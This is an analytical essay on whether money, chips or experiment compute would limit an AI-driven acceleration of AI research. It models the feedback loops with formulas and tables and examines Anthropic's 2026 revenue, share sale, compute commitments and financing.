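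Those companies may soon produce the evidence anyway, if AI systems increase their research labour much faster than their stock of chips. Software progress should then speed up if it depends mainly on labour, but grow only about as fast as the stock of chips if it depends mainly on compute. Outsiders could tell which was happening only if companies published both their efficiency gains and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report both.

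## The view that revenue and software progress speed each other up

On the feedback view, a developer's capital comes partly from its own AI, because better models bring in revenue that pays for the next ones. The two views discussed so far instead treat capital as outside funding that eventually stops. If the feedback view is right, whether capital limits progress before or during an explosion depends on how strong and how fast this feedback is, because the money available at either time depends on how quickly AI has improved until then.

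### The software loop on its own

Cunningham and colleagues build their model one loop at a time. The strength of each link in a loop is its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop.

Suppose that in the software loop, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 1% more capable, which speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.6%. The loop then has a strength of 0.6. Each 1% rise in efficiency makes the monthly gains only 0.6% larger, so they shrink as a share of total efficiency, and progress fades. With a strength above 1, the monthly gains would grow faster than the total, and progress would accelerate on fixed hardware.

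Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, by giving researchers better tools or by using up the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this direct effect has been too weak to sustain growth without ever more research effort.

The software loop may also weaken as it runs, because AI will probably help with some algorithms more than others. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would still need half the original compute, so efficiency could only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI starts improving the other step too.

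### Adding the loops that run through money

Money enters the model when better AI raises revenue and the developer spends it on inputs. Some of it buys training compute and data, which improve the next model even if nobody finds a better algorithm. The rest buys experiment compute and internal inference, which speed up the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress sustains its own acceleration if three parts add up to more than 1:

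software loop + money loop through training compute and data + money loop through research > 1

In symbols, the condition is:

*a* × *c* ÷ (1 − *f*) + *y* × (*t* + *d*) + *a* × *y* × (*e* + *k*) ÷ (1 − *f*) > 1

Each letter stands for one link. The last column gives values for an invented company.

| Symbol | A 1% increase in | raises | by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | algorithmic efficiency | capability | 1% |
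| *t* | training compute | capability | 1% |
| *d* | data | capability | 0 |
| *y* | capability | revenue | 0.3% |
| *c* | capability | the speed of finding better algorithms | 0.6% |
| *e* + *k* | experiment compute and internal inference | the speed of finding better algorithms | 0.5% in total |
| *f* | algorithmic efficiency | the speed of finding better algorithms, directly | 0 |

The software loop is again 0.6. The loop through training compute and data adds 0.3 × (1 + 0) = 0.3, and the loop through research adds 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Progress from software alone would fade, but reinvestment raises the total to 1.05, so progress accelerates.

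The formula assumes that the company keeps spending the same share of its revenue on each input, that chip prices don't rise, and that money turns into chips without delay. If those assumptions hold and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, progress would continue as follows.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stay fixed | 6 months | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
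| Revenue buys more chips | 6 months | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

A total of 1.05 therefore produces a very weak explosion. The company would need about 13 years to double its pace of progress, and its algorithms would have to become about 70 billion times more efficient in that time. If the software loop had a strength of 0.9 instead, the pace would double in a little over two years with reinvestment but would still fade without it. Reinvestment makes the most difference when software progress can almost sustain itself.

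All three views fit into this formula. If the software loop alone exceeds 1, a developer that loses its funding progresses more slowly than it otherwise would, but its progress still accelerates, as the existing-hardware view holds. If only the total exceeds 1, losing funding ends the acceleration, even after AI has taken over the research. If the total is below 1, progress fades unless someone outside the loop keeps adding money or labour, which is close to the continued-spending view.

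The formula is a special case of a more general result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper models an economy with several research sectors, in which discoveries and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Ideas get harder to find in every sector, but discoveries in one sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

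Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on recent AI trends, in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result suggests very rapid growth rather than a specific date. Six years is long enough to build data centres and chip factories, so money would matter throughout. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but nobody knows how fast that would be.

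### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated only the software loop. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. Past models trained with ten times as much compute have scored about 15 points higher, so each extra point takes roughly 17% more effective compute.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which puts the returns to research effort at 1. Research effort then has to grow as fast as efficiency, or progress slows down. For better algorithms to supply the next point, each point must raise research effort by about as much as the efficiency gain that produced it. They put this threshold at 15%, which differs from the 17% only because they treat a logarithm as a percentage. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so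 Anthropic would reach the threshold if the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a gain per point below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. In the formula, 9% per point gives the software loop a strength of a little under 0.6.

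Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. That figure also measures staff productivity, and staff are only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and the other inputs stay the same, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total research output about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

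But gains can rise over time and still produce the same average. A gain of 4% for each of the first eight points and 14% for each of the last eight would also come to about fourfold, and would put the most recent points close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gains are growing. They report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run its own coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In a test of research decisions, Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

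The threshold is uncertain too. Ho's higher estimate of software progress would roughly halve it, to 7%. If the 9% is right, the software loop would then already be strong enough. But research effort must have grown faster since companies began to run so many coding models, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold. The calibration therefore cannot establish whether the industry is now above or below the threshold.

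More recently, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI itself, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

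ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development might speed up further. Anthropic withheld many of the details, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

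The doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's other inputs also grew. In the first nine months of 2026, the company spent more than four times as much on compute and infrastructure as it had a year earlier, and its headcount rose by about 170%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. METR's finding supports the claim that AI now contributes to the pace more strongly than it supports the claim that this contribution could keep growing on fixed hardware.

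### How strong the money loops might be

Cunningham and colleagues leave the money loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect these loops to be slower, and list measuring them as future work. Their figures allow only a crude guess at how strongly revenue responds to effective compute. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while effective compute has grown twelve- to fifteenfold. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of compute growth gives a revenue response of about 0.4, which is higher than in the invented case.

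That guess attributes all the revenue growth to better models, although some of it came from customers who were just learning to use older ones. It is also a poor guide to what would happen if every developer improved at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue grew "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and he blames a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. If he is right, part of a company's revenue depends on its lead over competitors, so progress they all share would bring each of them less revenue than progress it made alone.

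The loop looks weak so far for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies can still grow for some time by taking a larger share of other firms' spending. But eventually their revenue can keep rising only if the economy grows too, and it may not grow fast enough to support the investment.

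The capabilities that speed up AI research may not be the ones customers want. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might become excellent at improving training code, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at messier work. Software progress would then speed up while revenue lagged, and the developer would have to persuade investors to fund progress that its customers could not yet see.

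Extra money may also buy less research than the formula implies. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes a standard assumption in such models that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. A larger workforce helps only if it can divide the research into useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

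*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related objection. If researchers differed only in how much work they do, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and treats the range of research tasks AI can do separately from how cheaply it does them. Spending on internal inference pays for more work on tasks AI can already do, but doesn't enable it to do new ones.

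### The difference in speed

The formula doesn't account for how much longer it takes to turn revenue into chips than to deploy a better algorithm. It shows whether the loops together can produce an acceleration, but not whether the money would arrive in time to affect it. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Benjamin Todd suggests that the algorithm loop could take a few months and the other feedback loops five to 20 years.

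If an explosion took only months, the chips bought with its revenue would arrive too late. The existing-hardware view would then be nearly right about the explosion, while the feedback view would explain how the developer had acquired so many chips beforehand. If the explosion took several years, revenue from one round of progress could pay for the next, and a shortage of capital could slow progress at any point.

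Investors can shorten the delay by funding developers before the revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue, and suggest replacing revenue in the model with the whole budget. The revenue response then becomes the extra money a developer can raise or earn when its AI improves.

Investors' expectations can change an AI developer's budget greatly and quickly. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. At the top of that range, with every optional share included, the sale would have raised about $74 billion, but it raised $81.3 billion that month. Investors could offer the extra money without Claude improving in the meantime. They could withdraw support just as quickly, and a developer might then run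 short of capital while its AI was still improving. Anyone who expects the feedback loop to run smoothly has to assume that investors will keep judging AI progress roughly correctly.

### Why steady growth in compute does not make an explosion

People sometimes argue that an explosion is more likely than fixed-hardware models imply, because in reality the stock of chips is growing. This confuses speed with acceleration. Since effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, their growth rates add up:

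growth of effective compute = growth of *A* + growth of *T*

Suppose *A* doubles 1.5 times a year and *T* doubles twice a year. Effective compute then doubles 3.5 times a year, which is much faster than software progress alone, but the rate stays constant. Growth accelerates only if at least one of the two rates rises. Steady growth in *T* therefore cannot start an explosion if *A* is also growing steadily, and it is not needed for one if *A* is already speeding up.

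The money loops avoid this objection only if they increase the growth rate of compute over time. An industry that expands its stock of chips 3.3-fold every year is growing extremely fast, but its stock would have to grow by a higher multiple each year to contribute to an explosion. Its spending growth would also have to speed up, unless chips became cheaper at an increasing rate.

Steady growth in compute can still matter indirectly. In the invented case, where the software loop has a strength of 0.6, progress fades on fixed hardware but settles at a constant pace if compute grows at a constant rate. The argument about growth rates also takes the loop's strength as given, but more chips for experiments might keep the loop from weakening.

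### "Closing the loop" as a business plan

Anthropic has presented this kind of feedback to investors as a reason to buy its shares. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

Anthropic explains the mechanism in an amended prospectus, quoted by Apexa Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Each version of Claude helps build the next, so Anthropic believes the compute it sets aside for its own use "compounds these gains". Valued at customer prices, this internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Claude also makes sales and operations staff more productive, so some of this use raises revenue without first producing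 a better model.

Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence that the loop works, since the company is trying to sell shares, but it is better evidence of how the company intends to use its money. Investors who accept the plan are paying for chips now, hoping AI research will make those chips more valuable later. Their money strengthens the loop whether or not they are right.

The same prospectus also describes a limit on the plan that is unrelated to capital. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic warns that it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", although it has not found that any current model exceeds it. The company does not currently expect that Claude could safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering changing its safety policy to keep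 people in control of that work. If it does, the software loop could run no faster than staff could supervise it.

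## Whether money or hardware supply limits new models today

Supporters of all three views tend to agree that, until AI can do the research, a developer's progress depends on how much it can spend. Anthropic's experience in 2026 only partly fits this. The company had plenty of cash but too few chips, in part because it had ordered cautiously in earlier years.

### Why a developer may not dare to order more

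Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained this caution to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thought AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" were probably one to three years away. He was much less sure how soon customers would then pay trillions of dollars for them, which might take one year or conceivably five. Yet Anthropic had to order its computing capacity for 2027 a year or two ahead.

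Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current revenue scaled up to a full year, had grown about tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If the trend continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of that year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. On that forecast, Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion worth of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But Amodei said that if revenue came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy.

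The table compares that order with a smaller one that Amodei also mentioned, of $300 billion a year. The table assumes all revenue goes towards compute.

| Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Result of ordering $1 trillion a year | Result of ordering $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth continues) | Breaks even | $700 billion left over |
| $800 billion (growth slightly slower) | $200 billion short | $500 billion left over |
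| $250 billion (growth is fivefold) | $750 billion short | $50 billion short |
| $100 billion (growth comes a year late) | $900 billion short | $200 billion short |

A developer that orders too little compute loses customers and research time, but ordering far too much could put it out of business. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough to do well if growth was strong, but not enough for another tenfold increase. In December 2025 he had described planning around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

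Patel objected that anybody who expected a "country of geniuses" would want as much compute as possible. If customers were slow to buy, the developer could put the geniuses to work on AI research. Amodei replied that returns diminish because each further improvement in a model requires multiplying the compute. He said that spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would bring some gain, but a forecast that was off by one year would destroy the company.

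Patel's objection gets stronger as AI does more of the research, since idle chips could then speed up software progress. Even today, a developer that overestimates demand loses money but has more chips left for research, while one that underestimates demand makes a profit but has little compute left.

Another reason Amodei gave for not ordering $10 trillion worth of compute for mid-2027 was that so much "can't be produced". His argument therefore doesn't show that money was the only limit, or even the main one.

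### Plenty of cash and too few chips

Amodei had guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* reports that quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Revenue then rose to about $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. Another quarter of growth at that pace would bring the annual rate to about $100 billion, in line with the tenfold trend.

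Anthropic had not ordered enough capacity for that. By April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The company's prospectus described a "compute-constrained environment" in which demand exceeded the available compute. A company selling shares has a reason to say this, but its customers' complaints support the claim. So does the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute, from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, as calculated by Tom's Hardware.

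New hardware then began to catch up. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question*, analysts at the brokerage Ashika put the third-quarter figure at $1.72. That implies a compute bill of almost $10 billion for the quarter, more than for the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Ashika expects the ratio to weaken again in early 2027 as more capacity arrives ahead of demand.

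Anthropic was not short of cash at any point in this period. At the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more among companies outside banking, according to Understanding AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the November share sale raised about $79.4 billion for the company itself. Adding the $26 billion private placement and the $132 billion it held at the end of September gives about $237 billion before fees. That would cover the $70.7 billion due on its commitments in the year to September 2027 more than three times over, even with no revenue.

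### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from about $500 billion to $900 billion because they come from different dates and count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the company left the total blank in its October prospectus, so journalists added up the individual deals.

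| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | An earlier confidential prospectus, which Reuters described in September | Expected spending over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable or due regardless of use |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum of the deals named in October | A mixture of minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in early November | Purchase commitments and leases up to 2045 |
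| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total on 10 November | The same commitments after further changes |

New deals probably explain part of the increase, since Anthropic took on about $245 billion in new minimum payments between the end of June and the October filing. The latest total of $895.4 billion excludes another $150–175 billion that the company expected to pay for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

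The timing of the payments matters more than the total. About $452 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate until then, Anthropic would take in about $290 billion, bringing its resources, including cash, to roughly $525 billion. After making these payments, it would have only about $75 billion left for more than four years of salaries, fees to sales partners and other costs. Its actual orders are therefore much closer to the cautious order in Amodei's example than to the ruinous one.

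They still carry a serious risk. Customers can leave at any time, while most of the payments are fixed (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Revenue could fall as well as level off.

### When a company has the money but fears to commit it

A developer can end up with too few chips because it cannot raise money or because it is afraid to commit it. If it cannot raise money, a loan would let it buy more. A loan does little for a developer that fears its forecast is wrong, because it would have to repay the loan in exactly the circumstances it fears. New shareholders help that developer more, since they absorb losses without having to be repaid.

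With $237 billion in cash, for example, Anthropic could place the smaller order in the table and survive every outcome for at least a year. It had much less cash a year earlier, so capital may have limited its compute in 2026 by limiting how much it could safely order in 2025.

Contracts with exit rights also reduce the danger. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips once they are all available, and can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. The contract could run into 2029, but Anthropic does not have to predict its revenue that far ahead. SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms, so Anthropic could lose the chips at short notice.

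### Who lends the money

AI developers can fund most of their new hardware with outside money. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced almost $50 billion of borrowing for a single Anthropic building programme. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, and lenders supplied much of the money before revenue jumped in 2026.

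In the largest part of the programme, Anthropic agrees to rent more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for five years. A company created for the deal borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips as they become available and rents them to Anthropic. The rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from supplying the systems, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom also covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

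Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this guarantee. They demanded 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Part of the difference is because holders of the guaranteed debt are repaid first.

Five other project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the same programme. Google promised to bear part of the loss if Fluidstack, the company that rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, fails to pay.

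Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic, but the case is weaker evidence about other developers, because Broadcom's credit backed 87% of the money for the chips. A developer without such a backer would pay more or borrow less. The guarantees are also vulnerable to a collapse in demand for AI, because the suppliers could lose sales and have to pay out at the same time.

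The next round of borrowing would also be much larger. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. At Amodei's rough estimate of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $200–300 billion a year. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $120 billion.

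Stock investors had become more selective by then. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November, and some prospective buyers cut their valuations of Anthropic from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, attributes the weaker market partly to worries about capital spending and demand.

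Anthropic nevertheless sold its shares at $83, above its proposed range. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares rose about 17% on 19 November, their first day of trading, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows. A record sale in a falling market is strong evidence that Anthropic could raise money, but it does not show that a weaker company could have done so in the same month.

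OpenAI has not yet tested this. It filed confidentially for a listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the sale would not take place in 2026. In the meantime it has sought private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and two people told Reuters that it hurried to secure investors before Anthropic's listing. One of the two put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion, with $70 billion projected by the end of the year.

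Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grew from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Its delay in going public is weak evidence that it lacks capital, since private investors may supply what it needs. The company has also cut prices on its cheaper models and told investors that usage rose as a result. A developer with no spare capacity would have little reason to cut prices unless the models had become cheaper to run.

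### Sites, power and chip factories

One of Anthropic's contracts with Lambda, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, is worth $34.9 billion. Anthropic had agreed to pay, but Lambda failed to secure the lease on a facility in time, so either company may now cancel the contract, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. Neither has given notice, and Anthropic says it does not currently intend to.

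Electricity causes similar delays. Epoch AI notes that a site with a large power connection and the necessary permits is worth much more than an empty plot. It says Anthropic used several developers because each already controlled such sites. In June 2026, the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. According to Observer, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had also committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, but Reuters could not confirm the report.

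How long a developer waits for hardware depends on how much it wants to buy. Epoch AI used data from 2025 and earlier to estimate the time between planning an AI project and using the hardware for different levels of investment.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | 6 months |
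| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Some projects are faster: Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual year or two. But a factory for the most advanced chips is much harder to build quickly, and a new one may first need years of permits and preparation.

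Factory owners face Amodei's problem over an even longer period, because they have to estimate today how many chips they will be able to sell in four or five years. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, chip manufacturers were as incredulous as investors. Today's physical shortages may therefore result partly from suppliers' earlier reluctance to bet on growth in AI.

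### What slower growth in compute would do

Epoch AI expects spending to grow more slowly as expansions take longer to build, even if investors remain interested. Investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before paying for the next step. Longer build times delay those returns. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI puts the date at around 2035 after allowing for longer build times.

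Anthropic's commitments suggest that developers may not wait for one step to pay off before committing to the next. If so, the slowdown should be milder but will not disappear, because companies still have to build the hardware.

A delay from 2030 to 2035 would roughly halve the growth rate of compute. Suppose growth in training compute slowed in the same proportion, from about 4.5-fold a year to 2.1-fold. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would grow 6.4-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold, and a gain that now takes a year would take about 17 months. If growth in algorithmic efficiency also halved, because researchers had fewer chips for experiments than they otherwise would, the same gain would take two years.

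The effect on new models might come later than the effect on the stock of chips. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

The size of the economy sets a further limit. In Patel's interview, Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and that this figure was tripling every year. At that rate, it would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029, at a cost of $3–4.5 trillion a year. Two more triplings would bring the annual cost to $27–40 trillion in 2031, more than half of the world's annual wages, which Patel puts at about $50 trillion.

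Amodei expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10–20% a year, far below the growth rate of compute. Once compute makes up a large share of the economy, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the economy. At 20% a year, spending takes almost four years to double, compared with less than eight months when it triples annually. Computing power could still grow faster than spending if chips delivered more computation per dollar.

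This would limit capital for the whole industry, so no developer could escape it by persuading more investors. But Amodei finds it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030, so he does not expect the limit to bind in the next few years.

### Which limit binds for which developer

In late 2026, the supply of working hardware is the immediate limit on Anthropic's new models. Capital still affects its future models, because more equity would let it order more hardware for later years without risking bankruptcy.

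Google is probably even less constrained by money. It has larger cash reserves, makes its own AI chips and is established enough for lenders to accept its guarantee of other companies' rent. Its expansion depends more on chip factories, power and construction than on money. OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's, but it has to rely on private investors until it goes public, and less is known about how much it could safely commit.

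By contrast, small developers' budgets usually determine how large a model they can train, because they can rent a few thousand chips with little delay unless the market is unusually tight. A newcomer trying to compete at the frontier would face limits on both money and hardware. It would have to raise tens of billions of dollars without Anthropic's revenue or a guarantor like Broadcom, and then wait for hardware while its rivals used what they already had.

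A fall in investor confidence would hurt newcomers first. Leading developers would probably feel the effect of ordering less hardware only a year or two later, once their earlier orders had arrived. The state of capital markets at the end of 2026 therefore matters more for the models that Anthropic and OpenAI train in 2028 than for those they are training now.

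## How much faster research can go with a fixed stock of experiment compute

If a developer can no longer pay for new chips when AI takes over its research, its progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

### Why AI research needs experiments

Researchers usually can't predict from theory whether a change to a training method will help, so they have to test it. They often test it on models of several sizes, because a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives such testing as one reason most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments.

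*Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which AI agents did research on post-training, the stage after a model's main training run. The agents spent 3.6% of their session time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish on the chips. Reasoning infinitely fast would have saved them less than 4% of the time if everything else had stayed the same. To go much faster, they would have had to reach the same results with fewer or smaller experiments.

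Research could go somewhat faster on the same hardware if less compute were wasted. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested eight models from leading AI companies on research tasks with simulated chips, and found that only 52% of the chip time they used went into work needed for the answer. Removing all the waste would nearly double the number of useful experiments, but a developer could make that gain only once.

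*Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about the same 900-fold increase in research labour that Davidson and Houlden assume. It concludes that experiment compute would probably become a bottleneck, but that AI could draw many more insights from that compute.

### A formula for the limit

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this formula:

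*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much progress currently depends on compute. With α at 0.5, a 1% increase in either input speeds up progress by about 0.5%. ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ).

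If α is 0.5 and the stock of chips stays at 1, the formula becomes:

*Y* = [0.5 + 0.5*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. At a ρ of −1, for example, it is simply 1/*L*, so multiplying labour by a thousand reduces the second term from 0.5 to 0.0005. With unlimited labour only the first term remains, and the pace of progress reaches a ceiling:

maximum *Y* = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

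When ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*). The pace of research then has no ceiling and doubles with every fourfold increase in labour.

The table gives the ceilings, the pace with 900 times today's labour, and the pace if the developer then doubles its chips for experiments. All speeds are multiples of today's pace.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling on present chips | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with twice the chips as well |
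|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 18 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 100 | 13 | 22 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 30 | 42 |

These rows have very different implications for a developer deciding whether to buy more chips. At a ρ of −1, the developer gains almost nothing from automation unless it keeps buying chips. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to growing compute, so doubling the pace of software progress would only make up for the loss of new hardware. Capital would then matter as much as it did before automation.

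At −0.4, the developer would at first make about 2.4 years of overall progress in a year without new chips, and almost twice as much if it could double its chips. At −0.2 or −0.15, software would improve 10 to 13 times as fast as today before any new data centre was ready. More chips would still help, but a developer that couldn't afford them could achieve a lot in the meantime. With no ceiling, the pace would already be 30 times today's, and doubling the chips would raise it by about 40%.

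More chips speed up progress in every row, so a chip shortage always binds in the strict sense. The rows differ in how much a developer can do while waiting for chips or for the money to buy them.

The ceiling applies at today's level of difficulty, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If the returns to research effort, *r*, are 1.4 and labour is unlimited from the start, software progress would fall back to today's pace after an 11-fold improvement at a ρ of −0.4, or a 128-fold improvement at −0.2. Erdil and Barnett claimed that a ρ of −0.4 would end an explosion after less than a tenfold improvement. Tom Davidson, in his note for Forethought, was unsure where they got that figure, but it is close to the 11-fold result here.

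### What limits research today

One reader of Davidson's note objected to the formula's starting point. A company with today's chips but only one, very slow researcher could set its current pace of research to 1 and use a ρ of −0.4. It would then conclude that even billions of superhuman researchers could raise that pace at most sixfold, yet real companies already work much faster than that.

The company would be wrong to assume that neither input was holding it back, because labour obviously was. Davidson replied that the assumption is reasonable for today's developers, because they pay very high salaries for the best researchers and their researchers want more chips, so more of either must be valuable.

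This supports an α somewhere between 0 and 1, but not 0.5 in particular. If compute has weight α, the ceiling is (1/α)^(−1/ρ). Raising α from 0.5 to two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess from research spending, lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8 when ρ is −0.2, and from 6 to about 3 when ρ is −0.4. Lowering α to one-third raises the ceilings to 243 and 16. Measuring how much extra chips help today therefore matters almost as much as measuring ρ.

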